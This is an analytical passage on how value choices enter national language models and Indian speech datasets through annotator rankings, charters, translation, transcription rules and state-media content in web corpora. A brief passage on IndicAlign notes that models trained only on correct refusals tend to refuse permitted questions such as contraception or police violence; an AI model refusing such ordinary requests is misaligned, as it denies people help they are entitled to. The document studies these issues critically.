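Annotators produced 96% of the pairs by ranking four answers from best to worst. Their instructions were to rank by correctness and helpfulness, and to use safety, fairness, fluency and length only to separate answers that were otherwise close. An annotator who followed these instructions literally would rank a thorough answer containing a slur above a polite but vague one. Annotators working on sensitive prompts had extra training and may not have followed them so literally.

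The other 4% come from ratings on seven scales from 1 to 5, which the team averaged. All seven count equally, so two extra points for a suitable length cancel out two points lost for safety.

Annotators could also mark an answer #IGN if the model had refused without good reason. IndicAlign's safety data has no equivalent. A model trained only on examples where refusing is correct will probably refuse too often, including when people ask about contraception or police violence.

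About 40% of the annotators belonged to the project. A contractor supplied the rest, chosen from 70 applicants who had to rate answers, correct them and justify their scores. Everyone then judged 100 examples that already had expert-assigned answers, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough could continue.

Controversial prompts went only to staff at NASK, a state research institute, to spare outside annotators distressing material and to have people with legal knowledge judge the difficult cases. That makes sense for threats and abuse, but "controversial" also covered Polish history, economics and international relations, which distress few people in the same way. On those subjects, employees of a state institute decided which answer a state-funded model should prefer.

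### Switzerland's charter

Apertus, the Swiss public model, handles contested questions in a separate stage of training. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss AI Charter of 11 principles, such as being clear about what the AI is and is not, based on Swiss and international constitutional norms. A judge model has the charter in its instructions and uses it to assess answers to controversial questions. These assessments guide the training.

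Anyone can read and dispute the charter. PLLuM's annotators may have had sensible reasons for preferring one answer about the Warsaw Uprising to another, but a critic would have to infer those reasons from thousands of rankings.

The developers also surveyed Swiss residents on whether they agreed with the charter's articles. They concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values, and they plan to open it to wider revision. Most projects do less than this, but the survey tested only the principles, not the answers. Nearly everyone favours respectful communication, but people disagree about whether a blunt answer about immigration is disrespectful, and in Apertus a language model makes that decision. Because the developers drafted the charter before the survey, respondents could endorse or reject a principle but had little chance to propose one.

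### India after IndicAlign

Newer Indian projects still rely on translation, but they have added human editors and Indian subjects. The largest edited collection among them comes from the company Krutrim. *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025) presents 22,500 instruction pairs and 100,000 preference examples in ten languages. Most of the material still starts in English, either from existing datasets or from a model that invents new prompts. Software translates it, and 50 in-house annotators then correct and rewrite the results. A model trained on this data should suggest idli or poha before pancakes when asked for breakfast ideas.

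About 58% of the instruction pairs have explicitly Indian prompts, and another 10% have general prompts with Indian answers. The plan includes a category of "Indian Contentious Questions", divided into geopolitics, politicians, states, languages and religions, with no heading for caste. About 7% of the pairs, or some 1,700, concern unsafe requests, where the desired response is a polite refusal or a safe alternative.

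In a pilot, the company's own model did at least as well after training on the preference data in 60.4% of comparisons and worse in 29.9%. Both versions did badly in the rest. The 60.4% includes draws, so the model may have improved only slightly or not at all. A language model judged the answers on general quality, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether they became more Indian.

Sarvam AI had a different problem with imported answers, some of which contained Chinese political messages. The government had already selected the company to build a national model when the company released Sarvam-M, an adaptation of a French model, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI Launches 24B Parameter Open-Source LLM for Indian Languages* (2025). Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* explains that the company used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to write answers in formal Indian languages because it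 gave the best ones. A question about American Democrats redrawing electoral districts got a reply about China's respect for non-interference and the Communist Party's dedication to a shared future for mankind.

Sarvam AI used Llama 3.3 to check the pairs for political and cultural bias. The model flagged about 0.5% of them, and the company regenerated these, partly with R1 1776, a version of the same Chinese model retrained by the American company Perplexity. It rewrote about another 5% to suit Indian users. If these shares apply to all 3.7 million prompts that the company selected, it replaced about 18,500 answers for bias and 185,000 to suit Indian users. A consistent preference for social harmony over protest would be much harder to spot, particularly for a detector trained by Meta, than praise for the Communist Party in a reply about American electoral law.

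BharatGen, the national model led by IIT Bombay, also relied on Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote new question-and-answer pairs from Indian texts, and Qwen scored them for relevance, fluency, helpfulness and fit with the question. BharatGen's developers kept only pairs with full marks on all four. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) also lists IndicAlign among the model's sources, so the training data may include some of Llama 2's answers.

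Before scoring, the BharatGen team removed material that was offensive, casteist or "politically or religiously sensitive in the Indian context". Removing caste slurs is easy to defend, but a filter for sensitive subjects can also remove a good answer to a Dalit student who asks how to report discrimination. The team also made question-and-answer pairs from DharmaWiki, a site about Sanatana Dharma, many Hindus' name for their tradition. The team's list of major sources includes no equivalent for Islam, Christianity or Sikhism. A model trained on this mixture could explain a Hindu rite confidently but have seen few examples of how to discuss a religious dispute. These decisions are closer to a deliberate choice of values than anything in IndicAlign.

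Safety datasets also still rely on translation. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that English categories of harm apply everywhere. Their dataset has about 33,000 entries in each of ten Indian languages, and they use it to train a guard model, a separate program that checks requests and answers. But they took the prompts from a safety dataset by the American company Nvidia and translated them with Google Translate. The "culture-adaptive" prompts were originally in Hindi, so the Tamil and Malayalam versions reflect the sensitivities of Hindi speakers. The team also kept the original labels for what was harmful.

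*IndicSafe* (2026) does name caste in its 6,000 prompts, which also cover religion, gender and misinformation. Native speakers translated the prompts from English into 12 languages. *IndicSafe* found that models which seemed safe in English behaved inconsistently in the other languages. Because it is a test, it can reveal bad answers about caste but doesn't supply better ones.

Sarvam AI's later models come closest to locally designed refusals. The company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes safety data that cover India-specific risks, with all the answers produced in-house. Sarvam trained both models on computers from the government's IndiaAI Mission. An internal specification, inspired by the public "constitutions" of leading AI laboratories, guided the safety work. An Indian company therefore now decides what a proper refusal is. But because the specification is internal, Indians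 can't debate it as the Swiss can debate their charter.

### Annotators and their society

Local writers can supply knowledge that Llama 2 lacks, such as which office issues identity cards in Poland or what people in Gujarat eat when it rains. Their answers on such matters reflect their society well because nearly everyone there would agree. The same writers may not represent their society on abortion or religious conversion.

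Krutrim had 50 annotators, an average of only five per language. If they divided the work evenly, five people settled the wording of about 4,000 Gujarati answers. The company encouraged them to use creative judgement about tone as well as to fix mistakes, so a Gujarati model may pick up the tone those five people preferred.

Quality control can narrow the range of views further. PLLuM's entry test made the data more consistent by excluding people who often disagreed with the experts. Such a test suits judgments about grammar or factual accuracy, but when annotators judge fairness, it may exclude people whose disagreement reflects a real division in Polish society. High agreement among the remaining annotators is then partly a result of how the project chose them.

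Even a perfectly representative panel wouldn't necessarily produce a representative model. Suppose 60% of Poles prefer answer A to answer B, and each preference pair records the choice of one randomly selected Pole. The DPO formula given earlier reaches its minimum when

$$\sigma(\beta \log R) = 0.6, \quad \text{so} \quad R = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the factor by which training multiplies the odds of A over B. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, $R$ is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that started out giving the two answers equally often would end up giving A 98% of the time. Developers usually stop training before the minimum, so the real effect should be weaker, but it goes in the same direction. A 60–40 split among citizens can become near-unanimity in the chatbot.

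A project could avoid some of this by having annotators prefer answers that describe both positions. It could also compare its annotators' rankings with the public's. PLLuM, for instance, could ask a random sample of Poles to rank the answers to a few hundred of its controversial prompts, then compare the results with the rankings by NASK's staff. If the two groups differed mainly on wartime history, for example, the team would know to reconsider those answers.

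## Collecting speech and translations

Bhashini's main products are speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text, and translation. Neither is a source of opinions, so the data used to build them contain little about what makes a good answer. But the people who collect the data decide whose pronunciation the software is trained on, which spelling is correct and which of several Hindi words to use for an English one. A farmer who dictates a complaint to a government service sees the results of those decisions before any chatbot replies.

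IndicVoices is the largest speech dataset to come out of the mission. In 2024 it had 7,348 hours of recordings from 16,237 speakers in 145 districts, of which 1,639 hours had transcripts. AI4Bharat's entry in the AIKosh catalogue, last updated in December 2025, lists about 23,700 hours from 51,000 speakers in more than 400 districts. About three-quarters of the audio is unscripted speech by one person, and the rest is conversation and reading aloud.

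### Whose voices

For each language, AI4Bharat planned to record in 60–80% of the districts where most people speak it. It also set quotas for the speakers:

| Characteristic | Groups | Minimum share for each group |
|---|---|---:|
| Age | 18–30, 30–45, 45–60, over 60 | 15% |
| Schooling | None, high school, graduate, postgraduate | 15% |
| Work | Blue-collar, white-collar, unemployed | 10% |
| Sex | Male, female | Roughly equal numbers |

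The minimum quotas for age groups add up to 60% of the places, as do those for levels of schooling, and local teams could fill the rest with anyone suitable. Graduates and postgraduates together get at least 30% of the places, far more than their share of Indian adults. But the quotas also guarantee places for people who never went to school, whom a website or a volunteer campaign would rarely reach.

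The registration form asks about age, sex, education and occupation, but not caste or religion, which can both affect how people speak, even within one village. Without this information, a developer can't use the form to check whether a recogniser makes more mistakes with Dalit speakers than with Brahmins. The project had a practical reason to ask for less, since people in Madurai, where it began, already feared that the form was a fraud.

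Local partners found the speakers: commercial agencies for ten languages, language-promotion foundations for five, independent social workers for four and universities for three. In Jammu, older people were especially keen to take part because they wanted to pass on Dogri. They probably speak a fuller and more traditional Dogri than their grandchildren do.

### What people were asked to say

Each participant did up to 51 short tasks on a phone, in a session of one to four hours, for half a day's wages. Some tasks involved reading a script aloud. The project's 46,600 scripts consist of about 9,200 sentences from Wikipedia and 37,400 commands for a home assistant, a bank, an online grocer or a government service. Translators put them into all 22 languages.

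The government scripts cover 77 kinds of request about passports, identity numbers, welfare schemes and similar matters. In one, a citizen asks for a statement from the state pension fund and reads out a twelve-digit account number. A speech recogniser trained on recordings of these scripts should learn the official names of schemes well. It may do worse with a village's nickname for the same scheme, unless a speaker uses it in the unscripted recordings. Read speech of all kinds makes up only 9% of the 2024 recordings, which limits the scripts' influence.

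For unscripted speech, AI4Bharat wrote about 2,400 questions on subjects that participants could choose from, plus 152 easy ones to start the conversation. Journalists drafted many of the questions, and linguists simplified them, often with help from ChatGPT. After trials in rural West Bengal, the team also replaced scenes that were irrelevant there, such as changing hailing a cab to arranging transport for cattle or grain. In Madurai, almost everyone who was asked about a local attraction named the same temple, so the team added 8 to 15 hints to each question to draw out other answers.

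The questions contain assumptions. One asks for suggestions to improve local healthcare, which invites constructive criticism. Another asks what people do to keep the area around their house hygienic, which implies that this is mainly the householder's job. These assumptions hardly matter for a speech recogniser, which learns to match sounds with words. They would matter more if a developer used the transcripts to train a chatbot, as AI4Bharat did with other speech transcripts in Sangraha.

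Pairs of participants also acted out scenes over the phone, such as a customer haggling over vegetables. The team wrote about 900 general scenes and added others for particular states and districts. They assigned each participant one general scene, one for their state and one for their district. Hindi has 3,256 of the local scenes, and Dogri has 196.

AI4Bharat gives no list of forbidden topics, and its subjects included politics. But participants named their interests when they registered, and only those who chose politics got political questions. Many preferred sport and entertainment, so the project's reviewers asked local partners to find people who would talk about neglected subjects. Participants could also skip any question. The designers deliberately avoided only one kind of material, customer-service scenes in which people might reveal private information.

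The setting may have discouraged some topics too. A coordinator sat with each participant and listened to the answers, and the consent form allowed commercial use of the recordings. In Bodoland, in the north-east, people worried about privacy and about sharing opinions. Someone with a grievance against a local official had good reason to choose a safer topic, such as cricket. The team reports that some people still raised social and political concerns.

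### What reviewers rejected

Coordinators asked participants to repeat an answer if it was inaudible, too short or off topic. A central team of three to five experts per language then listened to every file and rated it excellent, acceptable or not acceptable. For each recording rated below excellent, they noted the faults from a list of 23.

Most of these faults concern sound quality or cheating, such as echo, background chatter or a speaker whose voice doesn't match the registered age. The team also checked for answers that a helpful coordinator had written for the participant to read, which would have replaced the participant's language with the coordinator's.

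A few faults concern what people said or how they said it. AI4Bharat added the category "objectionable content" after participants swore about their daily frustrations, and reviewers also used it to screen for hate speech. A speech recogniser trained on little swearing will probably transcribe it wrongly. That does no harm in a grocery app, but it could make the record inaccurate when a woman reports what a man shouted at her.

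"Factual inaccuracy" is a stranger fault to look for in speech data, because a recogniser has to transcribe what people say whether or not it is true. A wrong statement about the height of a dam is as useful for training as a right one. The list also includes "mispronunciations", although a recogniser needs to transcribe mispronounced words too.

Reviewers could rate a flawed recording as acceptable if a person could still transcribe it, so many false statements and odd pronunciations may have stayed in the dataset. Rejection rates were highest in the languages where the team had run several trials before finding a good local partner, which suggests that bad recordings caused more rejections than unwelcome opinions did.

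### From speech to textbook spelling

Indian languages had no clear rules for transcribing everyday speech, so AI4Bharat wrote its own and produced two transcripts of each recording. For the first, called Level 1, a transcriber typed the words exactly as the speaker pronounced them and a checker reviewed the result. An in-house expert called a superchecker then reviewed it again and converted the words to textbook spelling for the Level 2 transcript. Many transcribers at first resisted typing non-standard spellings because they felt it betrayed the proper way of writing.

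One Punjabi speaker was talking about this very subject. The sentence says roughly that nobody speaks pure Punjabi and that young people today use English words in it. In Roman letters, it begins:

| Version | Opening words |
|---|---|
| Level 1, as spoken | shudh punjabi koi bolda ni hega te angreji de shabad |
| Level 2, standardised | shudh punjabi koi bolda nahi hega ate angrezi de shabad |

Level 2 keeps the speaker's complaint that nobody speaks pure Punjabi, along with the word order and vocabulary, including the English word "youth". It changes 6 of the 27 words, which makes the Punjabi purer than the speaker's. It replaces the short spoken forms of "not" and "and" with fuller ones, and restores the *z* in *angrezi* ("English"), which the speaker pronounced as a *j*. It also changes the spoken form of "is" twice and corrects the spelling of "generation".

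These changes affect how well a recogniser appears to work. The usual measure is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the recogniser substitutes, deletes and inserts, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a recogniser hears this sentence perfectly and writes it as spoken. If the tester treats Level 2 as correct, the error rate is 6/27, or 22%. That is higher than the 12.9% that AI4Bharat's own recogniser averaged on all its Punjabi test recordings. Google's USM model scored 35.7% on the same test, and some of that gap could come from different spelling conventions, not from mishearing.

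*Indic Voice Technologies For An Inclusive Digital India*, a guide for developers by Desai, Sujith P and colleagues, recommends two-level transcription as good practice. The guide, which has a foreword by Bhashini's chief executive, also advises developers not to rely on word error rate alone. It suggests testing whether a system correctly identifies what the user wants, a measure less easily distorted by spelling conventions.

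The Hindi rules show in more detail what Level 2 removes:

| As spoken | Meaning | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| haspataal | hospital | aspataal |
| karenga | will do | karega |
| bol riya | speaking | bol rahaa |
| mere ko | to me | no change, although the textbook form is *mujhe* |
| hav, aho | yes | no change, although the textbook form is *haan* |
| chai-vai | tea and so on | no change |

Supercheckers change a word to its standard form if the two sound similar, but leave it alone if the change would substitute a word the speaker didn't say. This rule is sensible for training a speech recogniser, which has to link letters to sounds. It also preserves some nonstandard forms, such as *mere ko*.

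Level 2 removes forms that help show where a speaker comes from. *Karenga* is typical of Mumbai and Hyderabad, and *bol riya* of Bhopal and parts of western Uttar Pradesh. The guidelines also treat everyday speech as careless. AI4Bharat calls *muje*, a common pronunciation of *mujhe*, "lazily spoken", and the Hindi rules have a heading for "colloquial tardiness". The practical argument for standard spelling is that dictionaries and other software may not recognise *muje*. The project publishes both levels, so developers who disagree can train on Level 1.

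### Norway's two standards

Norway has two official written forms of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk, but no official spoken form. Politicians speak their own dialects in parliament, so transcribers have to choose a written form that may not match what the speaker said.

The National Library's Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus contains about 140 hours of these debates, with 87% of the transcripts in Bokmål and 13% in Nynorsk. The transcribers marked words that belong to neither standard and added standard equivalents, similar to AI4Bharat's two levels of transcription.

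Someone from Tromsø might say *æ veit ikkje* for "I don't know". Writing this in Bokmål, as *jeg vet ikke*, changes all three words, while the Nynorsk *eg veit ikkje* changes only the first. A speech recogniser trained mostly on Bokmål transcripts will tend to write the Bokmål version, even though it is further from what the person said.

A second standard reduces the loss for some Norwegians but can't remove it, because neither standard has the northern *æ* for "I". Hindi speakers have only one textbook standard. The speakers recorded also differ. Norway's parliamentary recordings are full of political argument among elected politicians, while IndicVoices has farmers and pensioners answering a stranger's questions.

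### Pictures instead of questions

Project Vaani also collects Indian speech. Google funds it and runs it with the Indian Institute of Science and its technology park, ARTPARK. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 31,270 hours of audio from 158,441 speakers in 165 districts, with transcripts for 2,067 hours. That is more audio than IndicVoices has, from three times as many speakers, but each speaker contributes only about 12 minutes on average, compared with 28 in IndicVoices.

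Vaani organizes its collection by district rather than by language. Its contractors look for at least 800 people in each district and encourage them to speak as they do at home. The participants name the language themselves. This has produced recordings in 109 languages and dialects, including Bhojpuri, which is not on Bhashini's list of 22 languages. The recordings also include Malvani, which linguists may call a dialect of Konkani but many of its speakers consider a separate language.

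These names don't always correspond to clear differences in speech. Pulikodan and colleagues trained a program to identify 42 of the languages, using ten hours of speech for each. It scored 99 out of 100 for Garo but only 26 for Hindi and 21 for Maithili, which it often confused with closely related languages. Two neighbours who talk alike may give their language different names. The team also found that a speech recogniser trained on the Hindi of one state worked better in nearby states than in distant ones, so the name "Hindi" itself covers a lot of variation.

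Vaani shows people photographs and records them describing each one for 10 to 20 seconds. Contractors took 1,700 to 2,000 new pictures per district, on subjects chosen to suit the area. The pictures are meant to leave people freer to choose their own words than a written question would, since they might repeat its wording. Pictures also avoid the assumptions in a question, such as one about hygiene, and let people who can't read take part on equal terms.

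But the pictures may not show people, recognisable logos or privately owned objects. These rules protect privacy but also limit what the speech contains. A Hindi speaker describing a well or a hillside rarely has to decide how much respect to show somebody or what to call an aunt. The IndicVoices phone scenes, in which people play a shopkeeper or an artisan, should produce more of these choices. Vaani's reviewers also check that each description is relevant to the picture, so a speaker who sees a road and complains about the contractor might fail the check.

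The projects use different methods but share some transcription rules. Vaani, whose data an American company pays for, adapted its guidelines from the September 2022 version used by Bhashini, a government programme. Transcribers leave grammatical mistakes and slang unchanged, but after a mispronounced word they add the correct one in curly brackets.

### Choosing one translation

Transcribers may standardize spelling, but they normally keep the speaker's choice of words. Hindi has two common words for "book", *kitab*, which came from Arabic through Persian, and *pustak*, which came from Sanskrit. If someone says *kitap*, transcribers following the IndicVoices rules write *kitab*, not *pustak*. They also restore the *f* in *faisla* ("decision"), a sound that entered Hindi with Persian and Arabic words.

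A translator who starts from the English word "book" has to choose a Hindi word for it without a Hindi speaker to follow. The choice can be political, because Hindi shares its Persian vocabulary with Urdu, and many supporters of Hindi have wanted to keep the languages apart. Under Article 351 of India's constitution, the government must develop Hindi by drawing "primarily on Sanskrit and secondarily on other languages" for new vocabulary. A state commission has coined official technical terms since 1961, including *sanganak* for "computer", though most people say *kampyutar*.

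IndicVoices contains both formal and everyday word choices. In the Maithili version of a Wikipedia sentence about the duties of a superintendent of police, the words for "superintendent", "administration" and "responsible" are derived from Sanskrit, although Maithili speakers also use *jimmedar*, from Persian, for "responsible". But in the banking and government scripts, the Konkani translator kept the English words "block" and "holdings", and the Sindhi translator kept "passbook statement".

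The difference probably comes from the instructions. AI4Bharat wanted the commands in colloquial language, with English mixed in as people use it, but chose the Wikipedia sentences partly to cover words that are rare in conversation. A translation model trained on text like this could learn to write about the police in formal Sanskrit-derived language and about bank accounts in a mixture of English and the local language, even if nobody prefers one register for everything.

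Translation software turns such choices into defaults because it usually outputs the most probable translation. If human translators chose *pustak* only slightly more often than *kitab*, a model trained on their work may write *pustak* nearly every time. Similarly, the answer that most of a small group of annotators preferred can come to dominate a chatbot's responses.

Translators also have to add information that English leaves out. One of the home-assistant commands begins "Can you change", and its Hindi version uses *tum*, the familiar word for "you", with the masculine verb form *sakte ho*, so the speaker addresses the machine as a familiar male. The translator could have used the respectful *aap* or the feminine *sakti ho*. Translators can sometimes avoid choosing a gender, but only if the grammar offers a natural way to do so. In a Marathi command about an order for room freshener,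 the verb agrees with the status of the order, so the sentence doesn't reveal the customer's sex.

English can also remove distinctions that two Indian languages share. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens in dictionaries that link many languages through English. Swahili and Japanese both have separate words for cooked and uncooked rice. A dictionary that connects them only through the English word "rice" can match one language's word for cooked rice with the other's word for uncooked rice. The same problem affects family terms, since a speaker in South India may choose among 16 words for "cousin".

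Tamil and Malayalam both distinguish uncooked rice (*arisi* in Tamil, *ari* in Malayalam) from cooked rice (*soru* and *choru*). A direct translation can easily keep this distinction, but a translator working through English has to guess it from context. More data won't necessarily solve this. Bella and colleagues argue that when a system's structure causes the loss, its makers have to redesign the system. Data that pair Indian languages directly, like COIL-D's, can preserve the distinction, provided the translators work from a Tamil sentence rather than an English one.

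## What state-produced text does to a model's answers

Official documents make up two-thirds of GPT-NL's public corpus and may supply most of the Manipuri text in Sangraha, but these shares don't show how the documents affect a model's answers.

The best evidence so far concerns China. In a May 2026 study in *Nature*, Waight and colleagues followed government-written news from newspapers into training data and then into chatbots' answers. They use the term "state-coordinated media" for news that the state has scripted or selected. Their collection has 530,694 newspaper articles traced to central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Both commercial and party newspapers print the scripts, so a newspaper's name is a poor guide to who wrote a story.

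### From newspapers into training data

The team looked for this text in CulturaX, the web collection that also supplied part of Sangraha. Their program compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents and counted a match if the similarity was at least 0.2 out of 1. Two research assistants checked pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% of these pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

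About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state-produced text. The same method matched only 0.13% to Chinese Wikipedia. The rate of matches to state-produced text ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that name political leaders and institutions, but was close to the average for football and the weather. A corpus can therefore contain little official text overall but a lot of it on the subjects where a government most wants its views heard.

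Only 12% of the matching documents came from sites the team could identify as government sites or news outlets. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most of the matching pages share passages with the state's articles rather than reprinting them whole. The team thinks this is mainly because standard official wording has spread across the Chinese web. Counts by source, like AI4Bharat's for Sangraha, miss official text that private sites have copied.

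Commercial developers don't disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised text from state-coordinated media. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such media and gave the first ten words of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX. One of the phrases a model completed perfectly lists the party's "Four Consciousnesses", "Four Confidences" and "Two Upholds".

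The team checked whether the slogans were easier to guess than ordinary phrases and found that they were probably harder. In a sample of CulturaX, only about 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The models had almost certainly trained on official text, but memorising a slogan doesn't show that a model's opinions have changed.

### Training a model on scripted news

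To test the effect on opinions, the team took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese text. They did this separately with three corpora:

- **Scripted news:** articles that the government wrote for newspapers to print.
- **Unscripted news:** other articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar in subject, year and length.
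- **General web text:** CulturaX documents of similar length, with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed.

The team then trained each version on the same instruction data, almost all in English, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's. The version retrained on 6,400 examples of scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

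Without the other two corpora, this result would be hard to interpret. People who write in Chinese may view China more warmly than people who write in English, so any Chinese text might have the same effect. The general web text tests for that. News about party meetings might also be more positive than most writing, whoever wrote it, and the unscripted news tests for that. All three corpora made the model more favourable to the government, but scripted news did so most. The team gives the models' answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" as an illustration:

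| Extra training text | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, it has a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

Single answers can mislead, though. Asked about local elections, the model trained on unscripted news mentioned unfair rules and government approval of candidates. The model trained on general web text called the elections fair and described China's electoral system as multi-party, which is wrong.

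The corpora also differ in other ways. The team matched subjects by broad categories such as local politics, so the scripted articles may cover more sensitive events within a category. Because the state also controls the newspapers that printed the unscripted articles, the difference between the two kinds of news measures what scripting adds but not the effect of ordinary censorship.

The experiment used only 6,400 examples of at most 512 tokens each, or no more than 3.3 million tokens in total. That is less than half the 7.4 million tokens of Manipuri in Sangraha. Because Llama 2 is weak in Chinese, the experiment is also more relevant to a low-resource language than to Chinese in a large commercial model.

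The 80% figure probably overstates the effect the same text would have in an ordinary training run. Models tend to retain more of the text they are trained on late in pretraining, and this model was trained on the scripted news last. The figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer adjective counts as much as a denial of autocracy. When GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, scripted news still had the largest effect. The team also repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 and reached the same conclusions.

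Training on scripted news also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. Hindi, Marathi, Nepali and some Konkani are written in the Devanagari script, so official Hindi text might affect a model's answers in Konkani more than in Tamil, though nobody seems to have tested this.

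### Commercial models and 37 countries

If Chinese text carries the state's views, a model should be more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into the same language so that the nine research assistants comparing them wouldn't know which language each answer was originally in. The assistants picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

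The gap grew with the size of the model. A language model acting as judge chose the Chinese version 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results. In a sample of users' requests to ChatGPT about Chinese politics, nearly half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so other people probably read some of these opinions.

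Control over a model appears to affect its answers more than influence through the web does. DeepSeek-R1, built by a Chinese company, gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions about China. But DeepSeek and OpenAI also used different training data, so this comparison can't separate the effects of DeepSeek's deliberate choices from those of its training text.

To see whether the pattern holds elsewhere, the team chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. Where the press was less free, local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the two were about equally favourable, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

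This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from Sweden in many other ways, but two checks support the team's explanation. The pattern mostly disappeared when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models weren't simply more flattering in Turkmen or Vietnamese. The original pattern also held for nearly all the models when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

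The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the phrase-completion test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country test with the newest models available at publication, and they report the same results. Their project website presents the replication and lets readers explore the data.

### How much state media small languages have

China's official text competes with a great deal of other writing on the web, but official text in smaller languages can have far less competition. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) measures how much text in the web corpora FineWeb and FineWeb2 comes from state media. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, found by searching the corpora for the web addresses of state outlets.

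The outlet labels come from State Media Monitor's *The World's State and Public Media Database*, which classifies outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. "Controlled" outlets are those whose content the state shapes, and "independent" outlets include public broadcasters such as the BBC. Some outlets have no label.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Of which controlled | Of which independent | No label |
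|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 0% | 37.2% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 97.4% | 0% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Hindi | 0.2% | 10.8% | 89.3% | 0% |

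A high share of state media in a corpus does not by itself indicate propaganda. Public broadcasters are among the few institutions that produce modern text in Māori and Scottish Gaelic every day, and a corpus without their text would rely more on other sources, such as the Bible.

The text may also come from foreign state media. State media supplied about 40,000 pages in Hausa, but Nigeria, where most Hausa speakers live, supplied only 323 pages in any language other than English. Nearly all the Hausa pages come from independent outlets, so most must come from foreign broadcasters such as Germany's Deutsche Welle, which has a Hausa service.

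These shares probably understate the amount of official text, because Li and colleagues count only pages on the outlets' own sites, and most of the matches in CulturaX were on other sites. For Chinese, they find that state media supply 0.2% of pages, an eighth of the share that matched state-coordinated text in the *Nature* study. The two studies used different corpora and lists of sources, but the copying of official text onto other sites probably explains part of the gap.

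Changes in which publishers allow crawling are also affecting the balance in English. Among state media pages in the English crawls, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Controlled outlets more than doubled their pages around 2016, and from 2024 the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold as publishers opted out of crawling. State media of all kinds still made up only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025. But if independent broadcasters in small languages opt out too, controlled outlets could soon supply most of the news text in those languages.

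### Whose Uyghur?

Li and colleagues give totals by language and by country but don't combine them, so their figures don't show which states supply the Uyghur pages, and the Uyghur figure can't be read as the Chinese government's share of the language's web text. Of the 166,000 Uyghur pages in the corpus, about 29,500 come from state media and about 17,300 from controlled outlets. China's share of the Uyghur pages is at most 10.4%, assuming it supplied none of the unlabelled ones. It would reach that limit if it supplied every controlled page.

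The real share is probably lower, because the "controlled" label also covers Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster whose Uyghur service reported on the detention camps in Xinjiang. State Media Monitor still classes its parent, the US Agency for Global Media, as state-controlled in 2026. Turkey's state broadcaster TRT, which Li and colleagues count as controlled, has also published in Uyghur. These outlets and China's have opposing views on Xinjiang, so the answers of a model trained on all of them wouldn't necessarily favour Beijing.

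The other 12,300 pages have no label. Kazakhstan's outlets are a plausible source, as they have about 172,000 unlabelled non-English pages, of which at most 57,000 are in Kazakh. Such pages might be written for Kazakhstan's Uyghur minority, or they might be Kazakh in Arabic script that software misidentified as Uyghur. Turkey has more unlabelled pages, but nearly all of them seem to be in Turkish.

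Belarusian may have a similar split. Polish outlets have about 117,000 unlabelled non-English pages, but only about 18,000 are in Polish. Poland funds Belsat, a Belarusian exile broadcaster, so many of the 63,000 unlabelled Belarusian pages may be critical of the government in Minsk.

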